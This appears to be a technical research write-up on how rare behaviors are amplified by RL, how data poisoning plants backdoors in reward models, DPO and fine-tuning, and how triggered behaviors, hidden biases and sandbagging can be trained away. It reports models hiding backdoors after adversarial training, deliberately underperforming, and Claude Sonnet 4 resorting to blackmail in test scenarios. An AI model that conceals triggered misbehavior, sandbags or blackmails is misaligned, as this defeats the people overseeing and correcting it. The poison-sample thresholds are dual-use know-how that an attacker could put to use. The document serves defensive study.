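If a developer tests a model before RL and never sees a behavior, the test shows only that the behavior is rare on those prompts. Lai and colleagues used 200–500 held-out examples per test, and a rate of 0.2% is one response in 500. If none of 500 responses shows the behavior, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.02% would take about 15,000 responses, and if the behavior has a trigger, every prompt would have to contain the trigger.

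RL samples the model far more often than most tests do. At 64 rollouts per step, a 600-step run draws 38,400 responses and reinforces any that score well. This is in effect a much larger search for rewarded behaviors than the test before it, so a clean result before RL doesn't remove the need for checks during and after the run.

Reading the rollouts helps only if the reader looks for the right behavior. Lai and colleagues gave 409 responses from a Haiku run to Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content. It flagged 13, none of them server calls. They then used Claude Haiku as an auditor, with a prompt refined several times to catch unauthorized outside requests. In a check of 1% of the rollouts, it flagged 22 responses, but only one was a real server call, a precision of 4.5%. Precision doesn't measure how many calls the auditor missed.

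Counting tool calls at each step would have worked better here. The prompts listed no tools, so the model had no evident reason to use one, and the counts would have shown the rate climbing toward 100%. A developer can count easily recognized behaviors in every rollout, such as network requests, file changes and unusual phrases, and look for any that are becoming more common. Counting at every step matters most early in training, when most batches contain no examples of the behavior.

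A behavior can show up in advantages before its overall rate rises. In the Qwen run, the gap in advantage opened around step 80, but the recorded rate only began to climb at about step 160. When reviewing time is limited, it is therefore worth reading the rare responses that scored much better than the rest of their group, especially when the model suddenly solves problems it used to fail.

Even if a behavior turns up only once or twice before RL, the developer can score a few written examples of it with the planned reward to see whether the reward favors it. If it does, the expected number of groups containing the behavior roughly indicates whether the run is long enough to amplify it, although the number needed for a large model is unknown.

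Tests after RL should include the RL prompts as well as new ones. Haiku called the server on about 98% of training prompts but only 13% of held-out questions, so testing only on held-out questions would have greatly understated the effect of RL.

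## How many preference comparisons it takes to teach a rare-context behavior

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons for preference training, and 0.1% of the prompts ask about medicine doses for children. The right answer to these prompts is the more cautious one, and each judge picks it 70% of the time.

That leaves 100 relevant pairs. If judges chose at random, the cautious answer would win about 50 of them, with a standard error of 5, so 70 wins is four standard errors above chance. With only 10 relevant pairs and the same 70% win rate, there is a 15% chance that the cautious answer fails to win a majority (10% for a tie and 5% for an outright loss). Reaching four standard errors above chance takes about 25 pairs if judges pick the cautious answer 90% of the time, and 400 if they pick it 60% of the time.

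This calculation assumes that the relevant feature is already known, but training has to single it out from many others. Suppose 1,000 other prompt features have no effect on whether judges prefer caution. If each appears in 100 pairs, the expected number that show 70 or more cautious wins by chance is 0.04. If each appears in only 10 pairs, about 170 will show seven or more. Ten pairs are therefore too few to identify the real condition from the data alone, and learning it depends on what the model learned in pretraining about which features tend to matter.

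### From the reward model to the policy

In RLHF, two models have to learn a preference that applies only in a rare context. The reward model has to learn it from the comparisons. Then, during RL, the policy has to receive prompts from that context and sample the favored behavior often enough for the higher reward to reinforce it.

Poisoning studies measure both steps, because the researchers know exactly how many pairs carry the planted preference. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of the pairs, they added a trigger and reversed the preference. The table gives the 7B reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the less harmful answer higher:

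| Share of pairs altered | Number of pairs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 430 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that had learned the reversed preference as well as the ordinary one would score about 27% with the trigger. Training on 212 pairs moved the model two-thirds of the way to that score, and 2,130 pairs moved it nearly all the way. The reversed labels were about as noisy as the human judgments they came from, so the result is a fair check on the estimate of 100 pairs above. Rando and Tramèr did not test fewer than 212 pairs, so a smaller number might have been enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer.

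The policy was much harder to change. After PPO, both model sizes gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only when at least 5% of the pairs had the reversed preference. At 4%, the reward model already favored the harmful answer in 70% of triggered pairs, but the policy still behaved well.

Rando and Tramèr suggest two reasons. More altered pairs make the reward model more confident, which widens the reward gap between harmful and harmless answers. Their PPO stage also reused the prompts from the comparisons, so more altered pairs meant more triggered prompts during RL. With one rollout per prompt, a single pass includes 212 triggered rollouts when 0.5% of pairs are altered and about 2,130 when 5% are. A policy that initially answers 1% of those prompts harmfully would produce about two harmful answers in the first case and 21 in the second.

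How often the model produces the behavior before RL seems to matter here too. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, ran SFT and then PPO on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. When 5% of the preference data favored harmful answers after a trigger but the SFT data was clean, the rate of harmful answers after PPO stayed near zero. When the SFT data also included about 90 triggered examples, the same share of preference data produced the behavior in every model but the smallest. Presumably the SFT examples made the policy produce harmful answers often enough for PPO to reinforce them.

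Rando and Tramèr's SFT data included the altered pairs, which would have given their policies the same head start. They say their method also works with clean SFT data, which conflicts with Sanderson and colleagues' result. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on roughly 4,500 refusals during SFT, which may explain the conflict if it made harmful answers too rare for PPO to find.

The share of comparisons that must be altered also varies within RLHF, and it can be below 5%. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same comparisons but altered only pairs about violent requests. With 1% of the data altered, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to about 62% of triggered requests after PPO, and with 10% altered, to about 70%. The models also gave harmful answers to 23–25% of normal inputs. If those inputs were milder than the violent requests, the trigger accounts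 for only part of the gap. Targeting a narrower topic probably also reduced the amount of data needed. When Rando and Tramèr limited the reversed preference to a single harmful topic, 3% of the data was enough, although the behavior hardly spread to other topics.

In the dosing example, the RL stage could easily be the bottleneck. If the developer follows the 100,000 comparisons with 10,000 RL prompts from the same mix, only 10 of them are about children's doses. If the model gives a suitably cautious answer 1% of the time and GRPO samples 16 rollouts per prompt, one pass yields about 1.5 informative groups on average, no matter how good the comparisons are.

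### Learning directly from the pairs

DPO needs no sampling, so it can teach a behavior that the model starts out never producing. In a simple softmax policy where each response has its own logit, the first DPO update on a pair raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, however unlikely either response is. RL scales each logit's update by the response's current probability.

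In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with DPO after SFT on clean data. It gave harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered prompts when 1.5% of the preference pairs favored such answers, and to all triggered prompts at 2%, or roughly 850 pairs. When the SFT data had already included about 20 triggered examples, 1% of the pairs was enough. A faint behavior left by earlier training therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed, even though DPO doesn't need the model to sample that behavior.

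Other experiments put the DPO threshold higher. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on the same comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used. They compared randomly chosen pairs with pairs selected for their expected influence on training. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the ratings after five passes through the data:

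| Share of pairs altered | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Random pairs had little effect when they made up less than 4% of the data, which is close to Rando and Tramèr's threshold for PPO. Selected pairs had about the same effect at 0.5% (212 pairs) as random pairs did at 4% (about 1,700). The rating for random pairs drops as their share rises from 4% to 5%, so differences of half a point may be noise, but the advantage of selection is larger than that at every share from 0.5% up. This advantage took several passes over the data to appear. After two passes, the rating for 0.5% selected pairs was only 2.09.

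Rando and Tramèr found no consistent benefit from selection when they trained a reward model, though they used a different criterion. In DPO, at least, the number of pairs is only a rough measure of how much a dataset can teach. For example, 200 comparisons between nearly identical answers may teach the model very little about how to behave in a rare context.

Even a model that learns every pair may not adopt the behavior. In October 2026, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, reported a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs favored answers that were negative about AI when the prompt concerned AI. They checked how often the model assigned the favored response a higher probability than the rejected one in those training pairs, and how often it expressed a negative view on new prompts about AI:

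| Model | Favored response ranked higher, before and after | Behavior on new prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be DPO's objective, which depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. Suppose the favored response starts at 0.1% and the rejected one at 1%. Raising the first logit by 3 and lowering the second by 3 makes the favored response 40 times as likely as the rejected one, but the model still gives it only 2% of the time. In a real network, the favored response can even become less likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses may lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the favored one.

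The models may also have memorized the training pairs. Wu and colleagues report rankings only for pairs the models had trained on, so we can't tell from their figures whether the preference failed to generalize or generalized but rarely affected what the model wrote. They also ran each configuration only once.

Making up 2% of the pairs was enough to teach one model to comply with harmful requests, while 10% barely taught another to criticize AI. Some of the difference is probably due to the alternatives available to each model. Once a model has learned not to refuse a request, it has few options besides complying, whereas a model that has learned to avoid one neutral answer about AI can still give countless others. High accuracy on the rare training pairs is therefore weak evidence about $q$, which developers can measure only by sampling answers to new prompts from the context.

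### Whether the share or the number matters

Most of these thresholds are percentages of the same 42,500 comparisons. Rando and Tramèr's 5% is about 2,100 triggered pairs in that dataset. A developer with a million comparisons would need 50,000 if the percentage matters, but only about 2,100 if the absolute number matters.

For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the evidence suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. They tried to teach the models a simple behavior, writing gibberish after a trigger. The models did not learn it from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, which made up 0.0035%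 of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 triggered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate made a bigger difference than the hundredfold increase in data. In the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of triggered examples needed from 20 to 90.

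A likely reason is that ordinary examples don't contain the trigger and so barely change the weights that respond to it. Learning therefore depends almost entirely on the triggered examples, and the number of ordinary ones between them has little effect. Souly and colleagues also found that packing many triggered examples into each batch made them less efficient, and they suspect the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior.

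The number varies by behavior. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 supervised fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, in which the number of examples predicted success but their share of the training data did not. A more complex behavior involving tool use never took hold with fewer than 750 examples. Close to the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with nearly the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. For another complex tool-use behavior, planted during pretraining with 2,500 documents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a Pass@32 of at most 1.4% after the usual later training.

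Nobody has yet shown that preference training needs a near-constant number of altered pairs regardless of the amount of ordinary data. Souly and colleagues noted that earlier preference studies had not varied the mix of altered and ordinary data. The later experiments by Sanderson, Dutta and their colleagues don't settle the question either, because they changed the share of altered pairs without separately changing the amount of ordinary data, so the share and the number rose together. Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment used only one share of altered pairs.

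Rando and Tramèr argue that the share of altered data matters more than the total amount. Two passes of PPO with 3% of the data altered produced a weaker behavior than one pass with 5%, although the policy received more triggered prompts in total. But the reward model was also trained with only 3% of its data altered in the first case, and a second pass of PPO doesn't improve the reward model. Its accuracy with the trigger was 38%, compared with 28% at 5%, so it rewarded the behavior less consistently. This difference alone could explain the weaker result.

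The answer plausibly differs between reward-model training and RL. Reward-model training and DPO both fit a supervised loss to a fixed set of pairs, so the number of relevant pairs probably matters most there, as in SFT. In the RL stage, the number of triggered prompts the run draws matters, and for a run of fixed length that depends on their share of the prompt pool. Suppose a pool contains 200 triggered prompts and the developer makes it ten times larger by adding ordinary ones. If the run still draws the same total number of prompts, it will draw only a tenth as many triggered ones.

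Evidence from larger models is also thin and doesn't support extrapolating a threshold to frontier models. The largest policy in these preference experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% threshold for it as for the 7B model. In supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7B model needed fewer examples than a 1.5B one. *ToxScreen* (2026) shows no such trend. Models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters learned one planted behavior, but those with 7 and 70 billion did not.

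### How an accurate reward model can be wrong throughout a context

In the dosing example, suppose judges prefer the more confident answer 70% of the time on all other prompts. A reward model that always prefers the more confident answer matches their choice on 70% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of dosing pairs. Its overall accuracy is 69.96%, compared with 70% for a reward model that has learned the exception. Learning the exception would reduce the average training loss by only about 0.06%, so you couldn't tell from the accuracy or the loss curve that the model had missed it.

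If 0.5% of the test prompts contained the trigger, Rando and Tramèr's reward model trained on 212 altered pairs would have an overall accuracy of 74.3%. Their clean model scored about 73%, so a developer choosing between the two by average accuracy would pick the one that prefers harmful answers whenever the trigger appears.

These errors can occur without an attacker. When a context has no comparisons, the reward model applies whatever it learned elsewhere, such as the preference for confidence. When it has only a few, most of them may favor the wrong answer by chance. If judges tend to be wrong about the subject, more comparisons reinforce the error. For example, if general annotators pick the right dosing answer only 40% of the time, it still has a 17% chance of winning a majority of 10 comparisons, but practically no chance with 1,000.

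RL then trains the policy on these errors. Reward-model scores rarely tie, so a developer who counted informative groups would find plenty of signal in the context, all of it pushing toward overconfident answers. If the policy already gave cautious answers there, RL could remove that good behavior.

### Collecting more comparisons from the rare context

The direct remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which the developer decides in advance how many comparisons to collect from each context. Moving 900 of the 100,000 comparisons to dosing questions raises the number of dosing comparisons from 100 to 1,000. This cuts the standard error of the judges' preference on dosing questions from 4.6 percentage points to 1.4, while the standard error for everything else rises by less than one percent of its value.

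The test set also needs more dosing pairs than random sampling would supply. A random test set of 2,200 pairs would contain only about two. With 400 dosing pairs set aside for testing, the developer could measure the reward model's accuracy on such pairs to within about five percentage points. People who know the subject should label the test pairs, because if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the annotators' training labels, a reward model that has learned those mistakes will pass.

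*Oversampling* repeats existing pairs or gives them more weight in the loss. It helps when the pairs are reliable but the model hasn't yet learned them, as Pathmanathan and colleagues' results after several training passes suggest. But it adds no evidence, so if six of 10 judgments are wrong, showing each pair 100 times teaches the mistake more thoroughly.

Repeating or paraphrasing examples can also work less well than adding distinct ones. In one supervised fine-tuning experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model to label texts about AI as negative. After training on 100 distinct examples, the model labeled at least 99% of new AI texts as negative, compared with fewer than 8% after training on 200 examples made by repeating or paraphrasing about 50. The rest of the training data also differed, but Wu and colleagues think the narrower range of AI texts may be part of the reason.

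Increasing a context's share too far can make the behavior spread to ordinary prompts. In Pallakonda and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the behavior usually stayed tied to its trigger as long as triggered examples didn't outnumber ordinary ones. Of the 36 models that learned it under that condition, 31 showed it on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When triggered examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Raising the share from 0.1% to 1% leaves it far below a majority, but a dataset made up mostly of dosing questions could teach the model to be cautious about everything. Including ordinary pairs in which the confident answer is preferred helps prevent this.

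All of this improves only the reward model. For the policy to benefit, the RL prompts also need to include more dosing questions. Raising their share from 0.1% to 1% of 10,000 prompts gives 100 dosing questions, each with its own group of sampled responses. If the policy already answers cautiously 30% of the time, nearly all of those groups will be informative. If it does so 1% of the time, only about 15 will be. In that case, a few supervised demonstrations before RL would probably help more than another thousand comparisons.

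## Removing a behavior when examples of the trigger are available

Sometimes a developer knows which inputs set off an unwanted behavior, because users reported them, an audit found them or researchers planted the trigger themselves. The developer can then use *targeted training*, which means training the model on prompts that contain the trigger or closely resemble prompts that do. When the prompts come from a search for inputs that make the model misbehave, researchers usually call it *adversarial training*.

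*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines the goal precisely. Let $x$ be an ordinary prompt and $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the model's weights before and after the removal. The removal succeeds when

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

and the model still answers ordinary prompts as it did before. In other words, it responds to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. A model that refuses every triggered request no longer misbehaves, but it fails this standard.

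The definition suits meaningless planted phrases, but it suits natural triggers less well because a question about a child's medicine dose, for example, should get a different answer from one about an adult's. In such cases, the developer has to decide what a good answer looks like.

### The procedure

The developer first collects prompts that elicit the behavior and samples several answers to each prompt to get a rough estimate of its $q$. The developer has to keep some of these prompts out of training for testing. Choosing them at random makes the test too easy, so they should differ from the training prompts. For example, if the trigger is a user's profession, the held-out prompts should mention the profession in other words and raise topics that the training prompts don't.

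The developer then chooses between supervised examples and RL. Supervised training requires a good answer to each triggered prompt, which a person or another model can write. If the trigger was planted, the developer can also delete it from the prompt, sample the model's ordinary answer and train the model to give that answer when the trigger is present. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a related method for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The method uses self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, so nobody has to write correct answers. After another procedure had identified the trigger, 600 training steps on 512 ordinary prompts cut the average rate of the planted behavior from 95% to 1%, while the average quality score fell only from 3.57 to 3.56.

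The removal data should include ordinary text because a model trained only on triggered prompts can start giving the new answers to all other prompts too. Adding ordinary text doesn't have to slow the removal. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six base models, then removed one at a time by continued pretraining. In the removal data, 1% of the text samples contained the trigger, followed by the original text instead of the planted behavior. Twenty steps of 1,024 samples each suppressed the targeted backdoor. Only about 205 of those samples contained the trigger, compared with about 510 used to plant the backdoor. The same amount of training on text without any triggers left the backdoors intact.

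An RL run with the same 1% of triggered prompts would probably not have weakened the backdoors at first. The backdoors fired almost every time, so the sampled responses to a triggered prompt would usually have earned identical rewards, which give no training signal.

### A hidden political bias in a small model

Researchers tested targeted training on a more natural trigger, the user's politics, in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They used only supervised fine-tuning. To create the model organism, they told the model in a system prompt that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users who were certainly conservative. They then fine-tuned it on 300 two-choice political questions, each from a user with an obvious leaning. The model learned to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones, each with a probability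 above 99%.

The removal was meant to produce liberal answers for everyone. Liberal answers count as good behavior here only because the system prompt described a company that didn't want conservative ones. Runs with the roles swapped gave broadly similar results.

For the targeted runs, the researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to conservative users. Some of the training users were clearly conservative. Others had only a three-sentence profile mentioning that they liked guns, and many of these, such as professors and wildlife researchers, could easily have been liberals. The test always used clearly conservative users whom the model had not seen in training:

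| Training examples | Liberal answers to clearly conservative users |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 16 clearly conservative users | about 76% |
| 16 subtler users | 85% |
| 800 subtler users | 99% |

Training on 800 clearly conservative users also produced the intended behavior. Part of the improvement could come from longer training rather than from the larger number of examples. The run with 16 clear examples went through them 20 times, for 320 presentations, while the runs with larger sets went through theirs once, for 800.

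With 16 clear examples, the model treated both groups alike after three steps, partly because it gave fewer liberal answers to liberal users. Since the results for the two groups ended up nearly identical, the rate of liberal answers for liberals must have fallen from almost 100% to somewhere near 76%. The model had become less sycophantic, not just more liberal. By the definition above, this removal was incomplete even on the prompts where nothing had been wrong. The researchers did not try adding liberal users to the training data, which would probably have preserved the answers those users got but could also have taught the model to separate the two groups again.

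They also checked whether the model still recognized conservative users. They wrote the start of a sentence describing the user's political leaning and compared the probabilities of "liberal" and "conservative" as the next word. With the clear examples, in the second half of training, the model became less likely to call conservative users conservative. With the 16 subtler examples, this change came early and was almost complete. So the model may have stopped giving conservative answers largely because it no longer registered the trigger.

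That can't be the whole explanation, because after training on 800 subtler users, the model still described at least a third of the clearly conservative users as conservative while giving nearly all of them liberal answers. It also learned the new answers slightly before it changed its descriptions. The researchers consider the sentence-completion measure fragile, and it may not track what the model uses to choose an answer.

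### Training on the other users instead

In the untargeted arm, the same researchers trained the model organism on 2,400 clearly liberal users, again with liberal answers. The model already gave those answers, so the data contained nothing to correct. The bias toward conservative users still shrank, by an amount that depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Hidden views | Reduction in the behavior (percentage points) |
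|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | conservative | 88.5 |
| 0.00001 | conservative, different random seed | 57.7 |
| 0.00001 | liberal | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | conservative | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | liberal | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | conservative | 5.0 |

In the 88.5-point run, most of the drop seemed to come from a spike in the training loss around step 60. At the lowest learning rate, there was no spike and almost no effect. Two runs at the highest learning rate with different random seeds ended 31 points apart, so a developer could not have relied on the result.

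The larger steps did little visible damage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the original Gemma scored 57.4% and the model organism 53.6%. After untargeted training, a model trained at the highest rate scored 54.8% and one trained at the middle rate scored 55.3%, both give or take about 0.8 points. However, the model developed a strong tendency to answer "A" or "B" to prompts that closely resembled the training format.

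Sixteen clear examples of the trigger removed about as much of the behavior as 2,400 examples without it. The advantage was probably larger at lower learning rates, because untargeted training nearly stopped working. Lowering the rate also weakened targeted training on 16 subtle examples, but mostly because the model learned less from each one.

### Three effects that look the same on the training prompts

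Training on elicited failures can have the intended effect of making a model less misaligned in every context. It can also leave the tendency to misbehave in place but make the model less willing to act on it, for example because the model now treats every opportunity as a probable test. Or the model may get better at telling tests from real cases, either by overfitting to a few examples or by learning what kinds of test the developer can build. All three outcomes lower the measured failure rate, but the third does not change the rate in real cases.

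The Gemma results mostly count against better discrimination. After training on gun owners, the model nearly stopped giving conservative answers even to obvious conservatives. If it had learned a stricter condition for showing its bias, it would have kept giving those answers, which would also have fit the system prompt's instruction to wait until it was certain. The data distinguish less clearly between lower misalignment and lower willingness to act. The changes in how the model described users suggest that it acted less because it identified fewer opportunities to, but some answers changed even when the description didn't, which suggests that the tendency itself had weakened.

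Lower willingness is still useful, but it may be less durable. If a model behaves well only because it no longer recognizes conservative users, later training that improves its ability to recognize them could bring the behavior back.

A four-billion-parameter model answering two-choice questions is also an easy case. More capable models are better at noticing that they are being tested, and OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected alignment evaluation results. Success on Gemma is therefore weak evidence of success on a model that can recognize the developer's prompts as artificial.

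### When the training prompts miss the true trigger

*Sleeper Agents* used red teaming, a search for inputs that make a model fail, to find prompts that elicited the planted behavior, and then trained the models not to show it on those prompts. The behavior disappeared there but persisted on the true trigger, an outcome the Gemma experiments did not find. Anthropic concludes that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger better and so hide the unsafe behavior.

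A backdoored model can misbehave on some prompts that only resemble its trigger. If the red team's training prompts are all of this kind, the model is never trained against misbehaving on the trigger itself. It can learn to suppress the behavior only where features specific to those prompts appear. The true trigger may share few of those features, so the model may still misbehave on it.

The most important difference between the studies is probably the content of the training prompts. The Gemma researchers trained on real conservative users or on people with a weaker sign of the same leaning, so a single change could cover both groups. A red team that doesn't know an arbitrary trigger is unlikely to include it in its training prompts. An exact phrase or date is also easier to separate from similar inputs than a political leaning, which comes in degrees.

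The models differed as well. Gemma learned its conditional policy from two passes over 300 short examples and lost it within a few steps, which suggests the policy was shallow. Anthropic's backdoors were most persistent in its largest models and in those it had trained to reason about deceiving the training process. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The two results can both be right, since only one comes from training that covered the trigger.

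Experiments on a production model fall somewhere in between. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional scenarios that gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Supervised training on about 10,000 transcripts of good behavior in very similar scenarios cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. A plausible reason is that the model already behaved well in most scenarios, so the transcripts resembled what it was already doing.

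Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. Using the same prompts in RL had similar effects. However, training on near-copies of the test lowered the measured rate without reducing misalignment in separate automated audits.

A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest of these sets lowered the rate just as much. In it, users faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on it also gave better results in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak, but risky when the fault is a symptom of something broader.

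### Why the examples run out

As targeted training succeeds, the bad answers it learns from become rarer. If a model misbehaves on half of the triggered prompts, collecting 100 bad answers takes about 200 samples. At a rate of 1% it takes 10,000, and at 0.01% it takes a million. Red-teaming also gets harder because the prompts that still trigger the behavior are unlike those the red team has already found.

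A deployed model receives more prompts than a red team tests. If 0.01% of triggered prompts still lead to a bad answer, a service that receives 10,000 of them a day would produce about one bad answer a day, while a red team that draws 10,000 samples in total would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

A developer can keep training on triggered prompts after they stop eliciting the behavior, but the training has less and less effect. With two possible answers, good and bad, supervised training on the good one raises its logit in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the bad one. When that probability falls from 50% to 1%, the increase is 50 times smaller. RL also slows down, because bad answers become too rare to appear in most groups of sampled answers.

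This is a reason to keep some known failures out of training, because a developer who trains on all of them has none left to detect a model that has learned to recognize only those failures. Prompts from a second red team using a different method make a better held-out set than a random fifth of the first team's prompts.

### Password-locked models

Other work studies models that hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

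The unwanted behavior in a password-locked model is poor performance, which appears whenever the password is missing. Every ordinary prompt therefore elicits it, so $p$ is effectively 1. For removal, this is the opposite of a backdoor with an unknown trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, where the model already behaved well on ordinary prompts.

Repeated supervised training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorize. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B helped less, no matter how many were used.

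Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden behaviors that arise naturally may be harder to reach, because their models had learned a simple switch and training had already made the strong behavior prominent. In a toy task, models that had learned the switch from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning.

RL gave mixed results. In expert iteration, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the 64 best, for up to 50 rounds (32,000 answers in total). This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding errors in code. It did much worse in math, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem. RL failed entirely when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens.

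Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes the RL runs as reasonably but not extremely sample-efficient. It treats this as some evidence against a cascade in which a few lucky successes would quickly recover all the performance the model had been withholding.

A short round of supervised training on mediocre answers often made the RL that followed faster and more successful. The best time to switch to RL was earlier than one would choose based on accuracy on validation problems. Perhaps further imitation of mediocre answers makes the model's own better answers rarer, so RL has fewer of them to reinforce.

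### Training away deliberate underperformance

Later experiments made the underperformance harder to find and remove. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team create models based on Llama 3.3 70B that secretly underperformed on some tests, while a second team tried to identify them. The second team took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it many times and kept the version that improved most. In this setup, a single demonstration from the right test restored full performance in every underperforming model.

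The demonstration had to come from a context in which the model underperformed. One model underperformed on many tests, and training it on a science question raised its score on a set of cybersecurity challenges by 17 points. Another underperformed only on the cybersecurity challenges, and training it on other tests hardly changed its score on them. The researchers found after the game that one demonstration from the challenges would have raised that score by about 35 points.

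The password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain can't have come from removing the underperformance. Some honest models also improved by 10 points or more after a single demonstration. The method was therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving that a model had it. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests, which had unlocked hidden abilities in earlier work, nearly eliminated refusals but didn't improve any of the test scores.

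Supervised training on good examples can remove a triggered behavior when RL fails to. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to write subtly broken code when a trigger was present. The model passed about 65% of tests without the trigger and 20% with it. RL that rewarded correct code improved a version trained briefly in the bad behavior, but the score of a more heavily trained version stayed flat when the trigger was present. Supervised training on good solutions from a smaller model restored both versions, after about 80 and 100 steps respectively. In another task, where RL had failed to improve accuracy with the trigger, 10 steps of supervised training raised it from 80% to 98%.

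Average accuracy can hide a lack of variation in reward among rollouts for the same question. On four-choice questions, RL raised accuracy from 25% to over 50% for a model that had learned to pick wrong answers unpredictably. It had no effect on a model that had learned a fixed answer rule, even though that model followed its learned behavior less reliably than the first. A fixed rule tends to give the same answer each time a question comes up, so even if the rule is right on some questions, the rollouts for any one question rarely earn different rewards.

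These models had learned to underperform through direct training, and Jang and colleagues expected demonstrations to work on them. They note that complete, good solutions may not exist for the abilities that matter most. They suggest using examples from easier tasks or weaker trusted models instead, but leave most of that for later work.

### When supervised examples should come before RL

The choice depends mainly on how often the model already gives a good answer to triggered prompts. The table compares the push on the good answer's logit before any GRPO rescaling. It assumes two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The last column is the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains both answers.

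| Share of bad answers | Push from a supervised example | Average push from RL | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 0.996 | 0.004 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 15% |

The top row matches the political model organism before removal. RL on its 16 training prompts, with 16 rollouts each, would have produced about one informative group in the first pass. At that point, a supervised example gave 250 times the average push of an RL rollout. The difference almost disappears by the time bad answers fall to 10%.

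Supervised examples should therefore come first when the behavior appears nearly every time the trigger does, as planted backdoors usually do. Sampling 16 answers to each of 100 triggered prompts takes little compute and shows whether this is the case. If only a few of the 100 groups contain a good answer, a larger penalty won't help, but a small set of demonstrations probably will. The demonstrations don't have to remove the behavior completely. Once about one answer in ten is good, four out of five groups contain both good and bad answers, which is enough for RL to learn from.

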